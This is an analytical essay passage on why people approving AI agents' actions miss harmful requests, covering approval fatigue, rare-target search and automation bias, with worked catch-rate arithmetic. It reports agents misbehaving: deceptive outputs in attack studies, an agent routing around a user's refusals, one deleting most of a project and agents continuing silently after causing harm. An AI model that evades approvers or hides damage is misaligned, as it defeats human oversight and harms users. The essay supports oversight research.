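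Other studies also found overconfidence. About three quarters of HAT-Lab's participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, and a similar share said they often checked its output. Neither answer predicted who would notice an attack. People with high confidence noticed 8.0% of the time and those with lower confidence 8.9%. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible error. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some had checked with generic tests that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others had found evidence of the defect but misread it. Telling such people to check more carefully wouldn't help much unless they also learned what to check.

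Li and colleagues conclude that a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does, protects people. Their data only partly support this. Participants who noticed an attack had begun with slightly lower trust in AI, 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96. But in another of the paper's analyses, people with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate, 8.3% and 8.2%. The strongest predictor was whether participants thought the output matched their expectations. Those who thought it didn't were more than three times as likely to report something unusual, which is to be expected because the two questions are nearly the same.

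### Were technical experts worse?

The paper's most striking claim is an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals notice fewer attacks than everyone else. They did score lower with every warning:

| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

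Across all three groups, these rates correspond to about 44 of 357 scenarios (12.3%) for the professionals and 84 of 552 (15.2%) for the others. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about two points in the professionals' favour to seven points against them, so the data are consistent with no difference. The interval should be wider, because this calculation treats each person's three answers as independent.

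The more striking result in the coding scenarios could be due to chance. When an agent recommended a malicious package, no technical professional noticed, compared with 8.1% of general users. These percentages are consistent with 0 of 22 technical professionals and 3 of 37 general users. If both groups were equally good at noticing, all three people who noticed would be in the larger group about a quarter of the time. According to the paper, participants in these scenarios needed relevant expertise, so some of the "general users" may also have been experienced programmers with other job titles.

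If experts do notice less often, Li and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. An expert may judge the quality of what an agent produces and forget to ask how the agent produced it. They also found a clearer gap by education. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed less often than people with less education, 4.6% compared with 10.7%, though a degree isn't the same as expertise in the task. Technical skill gave no visible protection in these results, so an organisation shouldn't assume that its engineers can skip training.

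### Warnings that reassure

Some participants trusted the agent more after seeing warnings. Trust rose most among people who received the reminder or the alert and still noticed nothing wrong. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people apparently took the warning as evidence that someone had the risks under control.

This would be a serious side effect in an approval request. If a label reads "this action may be risky" and nothing bad follows, the approver may conclude that the system is protecting them. However, HAT-Lab can't show how much of the extra trust came from the warnings, because participants had just used an agent that seemed to do its job well, and that alone could raise trust.

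People who saw the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant, which the paper also takes as evidence that people welcome interruptions. But the high rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from those who missed the attack despite the alert. Those who noticed an attack gave a rating of 3.96.

### Does experiencing an attack make people safer?

Li and colleagues recommend training people with simulated attacks, in what they call a "security flight simulator". Their evidence is that over 90% of participants who had noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said at the end of the study that they would be more cautious with agents in future.

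This tells us very little about whether the training works. The figure leaves out the people who most need to improve, those who noticed nothing. Nobody tested the participants again, and no group received another kind of training. Saying yes is also easy just after learning that an agent has deceived you. HAT-Lab's own results add to the doubt, since people who said beforehand that they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks than people who said they didn't.

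Even if the caution lasted, it might only make people more likely to refuse, like Omar. To test the simulator properly, researchers would have to bring participants back weeks later and mix attacks with harmless tasks. Still, HAT-Lab could be useful in a course. Every participant rated its tasks as at least moderately realistic, and 84.5% said they were likely to recommend it for teaching AI safety.

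### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The 13.6% and 8.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show that people handle dangerous commands better than deceptive agents. Anthropic counted people who refused the dangerous command, while Li and colleagues counted scenarios in which people said they had noticed something. Anthropic's testers had the command in front of them, while HAT-Lab's participants often had to infer the attack from a plausible result. Some of Anthropic's testers may also have noticed the command but approved it because they were in a test. They would count as failures in Anthropic's study but as successes in HAT-Lab.

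Experiments that did measure refusals differ from one another as well:

| Experiment | How common harm was | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | Refusing a dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues, disclaimer only | Every scenario | Reporting anything unusual | 8.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Half of the requests | Refusing a forbidden action | 45% |
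| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | Refusing overreach | 60% |

Prevalence probably explains part of the spread, since people who regularly see harmful requests have a reason to keep looking for them. The kind of harm matters too. Yan's participants refused 79% of the agent's requests to post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% of its requests to phone the airport to confirm a flight, though neither action was part of the task. Many participants may have welcomed the phone call, so approving it isn't the same kind of error as approving a command that destroys data.

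Of the four settings, Anthropic's is the closest match for an approver who sees hundreds of routine requests and almost no harmful ones, so a sensible starting assumption is that such an approver will catch well under half of the harmful requests. The exact share will depend on the people, the requests and what the screen shows.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it gave in its earlier post, and suggests that many are approving by reflex. They may well be, but the new figure can't establish it any more than the old one could. If $\pi$ is prevalence, $H$ the catch rate and $F$ the false refusal rate, then

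$$\text{share refused} = \pi H + (1 - \pi) F$$

When harmful requests are rare, the first term is almost zero. If one of 1,000 requests is harmful, a careful approver might refuse it along with 29 harmless ones, while a careless approver might approve it and refuse 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful approver's catch rate is 100% and the careless approver's is zero.

An automated reviewer can have an even higher approval rate. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a second agent reviews actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted environment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this reviewer approves around 99% of these actions. The reviewer doesn't get tired, so the rate is presumably high because most of the actions are fine.

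Anthropic's better argument is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some of what they approve. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject one because they prefer a different approach, without thinking it dangerous. Reviews of finished code also show how much approval depends on what people are judging. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. They approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones, far below 97%.

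Users can also object without refusing a request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account, emphasising that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

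How people configure Claude Code is more direct evidence that they want fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice means almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission requests. These settings don't prove carelessness either, since a person can choose them deliberately and accept the risk, but they mean many harmful actions would never reach an approver.

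Some requests that reach a person can't be judged by reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command was `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, doesn't show what code it will run.

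## Why do people stop reading repeated requests?

Approval fatigue is when people check approval requests less carefully after answering many of them. As Anthropic's testers answered more requests, they refused fewer dangerous commands. At least four causes could produce such a decline.

One cause is habituation. The hundredth request looks like the 99 before it, so the approver barely reads it. Another is workload, since someone with 60 requests and a deadline can't read them all, however new each one looks. A third is a learned expectation of safety. After the approver has said yes to this agent many times and nothing has gone wrong, checking seems unnecessary. Finally, harmful requests may be so rare that people want more evidence before they call one harmful, and give up looking sooner.

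| Cause | Scrutiny should fall as | Scrutiny should recover after | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | similar-looking requests accumulate | a break or a change of appearance | Vary how requests look |
| Workload | requests pile up or a deadline nears | the backlog clears | Send fewer requests or allow more time |
| Expectation of safety | approvals keep turning out well | a bad surprise | Tell approvers about harm, or check less if the trust is deserved |
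| Low prevalence | harmful requests become rarer | harmful requests become more common | Add seeded requests, which are harmless imitations of harmful ones |

These causes usually increase together in ordinary work. When an agent rarely proposes anything harmful, its approver learns to expect safe requests, and the agent may also send a lot of them. Separating the causes requires studies that hold some of them fixed.

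### Warnings people have seen before

The best evidence for habituation comes from two experiments reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In the laboratory experiment, participants viewed 260 security warnings a day for five days while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Attention fell during each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week. It fell more slowly when the warnings changed their appearance, for example by turning red or growing larger.

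The other experiment measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store they believed had no connection to the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always reject, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. Some students always saw the list in the same design, and others saw a design that kept changing. Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who saw the fixed design rejected 55%, and those who saw the changing design rejected 76%.

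Workload is an unlikely explanation, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. A low prevalence of risky permissions is also unlikely to explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed one. The decline was gradual. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning in the fixed design lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 warnings that a student saw, this reduced the odds to about a seventh of their original level. With the changing design, each warning lowered the odds by about 1.2%, which reduced them to a bit under half of their original level.

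A learned expectation of safety is harder to rule out. Students who installed a risky app suffered no harm, and Vance and colleagues accept that this may have taught some of them to ignore the warnings. But both groups had the same experience, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. It could explain some of the 11-point drop in the group with the changing design. The analysis also covers only the risky apps. Without the share of safe apps that students rejected, it isn't clear whether the changing design helped them distinguish risky apps from safe ones or just made them more likely to reject any app.

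An older result that Vance and colleagues cite may be more worrying for approvers. Bravo-Lillo et al. (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed the message, and only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third of what it had been. Approvers are in a similar position when a dangerous command arrives in the same box as hundreds of harmless ones. Varying the colour of the box might keep them looking at it, but they would still have to read the command.

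### Warnings that are usually false alarms

People still heed some warnings that they see often. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites. In Chrome, they clicked through 23.2% of the malware warnings and 18.0% of the phishing warnings. Users were much more likely to click through certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm a website's identity. They clicked through 33.0% of these in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

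The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, and users mostly obeyed them, whereas a certificate warning often meant only that someone had set up a website badly. The difference in how users responded therefore fits a learned expectation of safety quite well. Approval requests resemble certificate warnings in that nearly all of them concern something harmless.

Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite it. The same behaviour gives that person a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Similarly, a coding agent that saves "don't ask again" answers will record a lower approval rate than one that keeps asking, even if the user is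 equally careful with both.

Within Chrome, users clicked through the most common type of certificate error most often and fastest:

| Certificate error | Share of certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time by which about half had clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

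Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, and they may be right. But the most common error could also be the one that users had most often found harmless, for instance on a favourite site that always triggers it. A person who clicks in 1.7 seconds may have recognised the site and correctly decided not to read the warning. The browsers usually couldn't tell a real attack from a misconfigured site, so the data can't show how many of these quick decisions were mistakes.

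Technical skill didn't make people heed warnings more often. Users of Firefox's most experimental version clicked through 43.0% of certificate warnings, compared with 32.2% for users of the more widely tested beta version. Akhawe and Felt assume that people who choose experimental versions are more technical, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. Such users may know better than most that certificate warnings are usually false alarms, but that knowledge stops helping when they meet a real attack.

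### Searching for something rare

Even a person who is trying hard can miss things because they are rare. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study how people search images. WBUR (2011) describes an example from one of Wolfe's talks. If 20 of 40 bags contain a weapon, a typical participant looking at the X-rays misses about four of them. If the same 20 bags are among 1,000, the participant misses eight or nine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a larger effect from an earlier experiment, in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

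Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 X-ray cases with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. A special session may differ from a working day in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

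*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate, but thresholds very probably do rise.

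When harmful requests are rare, an approver like Omar behaves more like Ruth, or refuses even less often than Ruth does. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the ideal threshold for refusing also rises as harmful requests become rarer. But that threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and approving a command that deletes a company's database may do far more damage than a needless refusal. The danger is that people adjust their thresholds to how often harm occurs and give too little weight to how bad it would be.

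Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, for how long someone keeps searching before deciding that nothing is there, which is closer to what happens when approvers stop reading. A person looking at an X-ray has the whole image in front of them, whereas an approver may have to scroll through a command or open a file. An approver who stops early never sees the evidence, and being more suspicious of what they did see won't help much. Rarity might therefore lower sensitivity in approval work even though it doesn't reliably do so in visual search.

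The effect of rarity seems to depend partly on feedback. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, people watching for road hazards missed a larger share of them when they were rare, but only if they received such feedback. So low prevalence seems to work partly by teaching people what to expect, and it overlaps with the learned expectation of safety. Approvers get an informal version of this feedback when they approve a request and the task continues without apparent problems.

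A particular kind of harm can be much rarer than harm in general. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An approver who regularly catches an agent editing the wrong file may therefore still miss the first request that would send a password to a stranger. However, players are not trained screeners, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

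Telling people to concentrate probably won't solve this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in which one of the breast-screening researchers explains the work, argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was mixing in short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it mainly lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. Seeded requests might affect approvers in the same way.

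### Have reviewers of AI-written code stopped paying attention?

*Habituation at the Gate*, the June 2026 study of code reviews, examines work closer to approving an agent's actions. Its 400 reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Over the same stages, the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

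The researchers checked several other explanations. The proposed changes didn't get smaller over time. Approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against the idea that every agent improved on the same schedule. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient about everything. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of changes written by people in the same projects. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' changes than for people's.

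That last comparison also makes workload a less convincing explanation. A tired or overloaded reviewer should become less careful with everybody's code, unless they decide to save time only on the agents' changes. The median time between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may be a sign of a growing backlog. But that time includes the hours before anyone opened the change, so it is a poor measure of how long people spent reading.

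This leaves habituation and growing trust, and the study can't really separate them, because nobody measured the quality of the code. If 28% of the agents' changes were good enough to accept at first and 42% were later, a perfect reviewer would produce almost exactly the observed rise in approvals. The changes could get better without any improvement in the models if people learned to give the agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks.

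The researchers favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would have approved more often but kept inspecting as thoroughly, so they treat the drop in comments as a sign of less care. That argument is weak for two reasons. First, a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably check it less. Second, reviewers usually have to explain a rejection but may have nothing to add to an approval, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as closely as before.

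Only about half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so and the rest didn't change. To judge whether the extra trust was deserved, someone would need to know what share of faulty changes reviewers let through early and late. If that share stayed the same while approvals rose, the trust was probably deserved.

### What practitioners report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Carelessness is probably more common than these figures suggest, because people may not notice it in themselves or admit to it.

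The interviews contain examples of most of the causes, sometimes from the same person. One interviewee said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring", which could be habituation or a learned expectation of safety. They also said there were too many requests to get through. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the generated code. Someone else had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This is consistent with the idea that a bad surprise can undo a learned expectation of safety, but it is only one person's account.

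People also sensibly save their attention for requests that seem risky or unusual. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. This should protect them against an agent that openly asks to delete a folder, but less so against a harmful request that looks routine, like the one to send report.csv.

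People may also stop reading requests if they conclude that refusing changes little, because they then have less reason to work out when to refuse. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a person's preferences from past approvals, because the record doesn't show whether an approval was rushed or considered.

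### When people switch requests off

Some people stop receiving requests altogether by switching to automatic approval. The April 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 105 reports to weaknesses in user review, and users had made this switch in 80 of them. The researchers say these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. This is the most direct evidence that workload is a reason people stop reading, but it is the researchers' interpretation, and nobody tested whether fewer requests would have changed what users did.

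One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off the protection was reasonable for the cleanup, but the protection stayed off after the task had changed.

Some of the 105 reports may not involve actual harm. Of all 290 reports in the study, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 pointed out a flaw without showing that it had caused damage. The reports show that switching requests off can end badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they come from public sources such as GitHub and social media, where people post about problems and rarely about uneventful sessions.

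Public reports also suggest that experience can make an agent look safer than it is. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% found out only later and 8% remained unaware. An approver who never learns about the damage will remember that approval as one more that went well. The reports probably undercount unnoticed harm, because people can't report what they haven't noticed.

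### One harmful request in a thousand

Suppose that an approver receives 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. Take the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment and assume a false refusal rate of 3%. On average, the approver refuses 0.136 harmful requests and about 30 harmless ones, so the share of refusals that stop real harm is

$$\frac{0.136}{0.136 + 29.97} \approx 0.45\%$$

That is about one refusal in 221. A training course that doubled the catch rate would barely change the approver's experience:

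| Catch rate | False refusal rate | Refusals that stop harm |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 3% | 1 in 221 |
| 27.2% | 3% | 1 in 111 |
| 100% | 3% | 1 in 31 |
| 13.6% | 1.5% | 1 in 111 |

Even with a perfect catch rate, 30 of every 31 refusals would be unnecessary. Halving the false refusal rate improves the ratio of necessary to unnecessary refusals as much as doubling the catch rate, but it prevents no additional harm.

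This weakens motivation, because everyday experience makes reading seem like a waste of effort. At 50 requests a working day, the approver would stop something harmful about once every 147 working days, or once every 74 after the course. They would also needlessly hold up their own work about three times every two days. They may not even learn when they have stopped something harmful, because a blocked action leaves no damage for them to see. Someone who approved everything without reading would make the right decision 999 times in 1,000, compared with about 969 times for the approver who tried to catch harmful requests.

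In an organisation where 1,000 people each answered 1,000 such requests, doubling the catch rate would stop 272 harmful actions instead of 136, with no more needless refusals. At the original rate, the refusals are justified only if a harmful approval does at least 220 times as much damage as a needless refusal. At the doubled rate, 110 times is enough. So the training could be well worth paying for even though the people who took it would hardly notice a benefit.

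The calculation slightly understates the value of refusals. People sometimes refuse a harmless request because they want the agent to do the job differently, and that can be useful. The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are among those the approver sees. If better filtering removed nine tenths of the harmless requests before they reached the approver, about one refusal in 23 would stop real harm, even if the catch rate stayed at 13.6%.

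## Why do people believe what an automated system tells them?

An approver can read every word of a request and still accept it because the agent proposed it. This is called automation bias. It leads to commission errors, where people act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

An approver makes a commission error by approving an agent's request to pay an invoice with the wrong account number, even though the invoice is open beside the request. An approver makes an omission error by checking the two file changes an agent marked as risky but overlooking a dangerous, unmarked third.

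Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable system too little. The term describes how someone monitors, so a complacent approver makes no error as long as the agent is right. Someone who does check can still make a commission error by misreading what they find. Complacency is hard to prove because someone must first decide how much checking the system needs. Closely checking one request in ten may be plenty for an agent that renames files but far too little for one that spends money.

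### The founding experiments

The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the founding experiments in the 1990s, as airlines were automating their cockpits. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

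Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can express doubt about a system in a questionnaire and still act as though it were right, so surveys of trust are a poor guide to behaviour. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of some responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

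Still, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to be wrong on more than about a fifth of events to do more harm than good. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally harmful, an assumption that matters a great deal when an attacker is involved.

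### Attention, reliability and workload

The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and automation bias mainly to how people allocate attention. A person with several things to do gives less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, which teaches them to look even less. Complacency therefore appears mostly when other work competes for attention, as it usually does for someone approving an AI agent's actions.

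A very reliable system may be the hardest to supervise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found significantly more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The evidence on workload is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes conflicting results on time pressure and suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

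Attention also helps explain why checking sometimes fails, since a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced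 radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These gaps overstate the bias because they include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, but experience clearly didn't remove it.

People's tendency to believe automated systems may have little to do with machines in some cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. A confident colleague might mislead an approver just as easily as an automated system would.

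### What recent studies of AI advice found

The size of the effect in recent experiments depends a lot on what people already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right about ten and wrong about two. When people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong.

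The 153 primary care doctors in the same project had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph, and wrong advice did not lower their accuracy in the same way. Xu and colleagues call them resilient. This could partly be a floor effect, because without AI the doctors' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had few correct answers to overturn. Experience probably also helped. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more often than the doctors.

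Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making up their minds. An approval request always shows the agent's proposal first, so approvers have to deliberately decide what the task calls for before reading the proposal.

A trial in Pakistan found that trained doctors were vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients after taking a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after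 adjustment.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show that it was useless. The other group also had good advice on all six patients, so the gap between the groups again combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a cleaner measure, which counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match a wrong suggestion.

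The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people accept what a system tells them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested for data. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Refusing an agent's request takes only one click, but working out what the agent should do instead can take much longer. Even people who make the effort can miss an error, like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* whose tests couldn't expose the defect.

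Other studies found little automation bias, or found that people trusted advice too little. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They measured automation bias at 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Military education may explain the cadets' lower figure, but cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, so other differences between the groups could also explain it.

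*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied an AI system's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors who hadn't received the assessments. This is some reassurance that laboratory results don't always carry over to ordinary work, although the comparison didn't count the errors doctors caught.

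### Making people accountable

Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In Mosier and colleagues' experiment with pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only afterwards, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

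Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps the pilots, as professionals, already felt about as accountable as an experiment could make them.

What approvers are held accountable for seems to matter more than the threat of blame. An organisation that blames people for harmful approvals but praises them for finishing quickly holds them accountable for two conflicting things. Accountability also can't help when the screen doesn't show the evidence approvers need, as with the leaking report.csv.

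### Adding a second reviewer

If two approvers each catch 13.6% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch about 25%. Their needless refusals will also rise, from 3% each to about 6% combined. If the same requests fool both approvers, the second catches nothing extra.

Skitka's results look more like the second case. In another flight experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across both groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Both members of a pair watched the same screen, and the second also had multiplication problems to do, so the second member's attention was divided too. People may also put in less effort when they share a job. The experiment was small for the number of things it varied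 and could have missed a modest benefit.

In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did training that told students they must verify. Students who had the two errors explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An approver who has learned to question an agent's proposals may likewise still not check for omissions. Alberdi warns that people tend to respond to "over-reliance" with training or new procedures, which don't address all of its causes.

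A second opinion is more promising when it adds new information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated six cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

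The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the ratings, but the ratings seem the more likely cause because they showed doctors which cases to look at. Wrong recommendations were far more common in the trial than harmful approval requests are, so an approver given similar ratings would probably see mostly false alarms and might learn to ignore the colours.

### Adding explanations

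Explanations are supposed to help people spot mistakes. For the public in the dermatology experiment, they mostly made the AI more persuasive:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Highlighted areas of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
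| Explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

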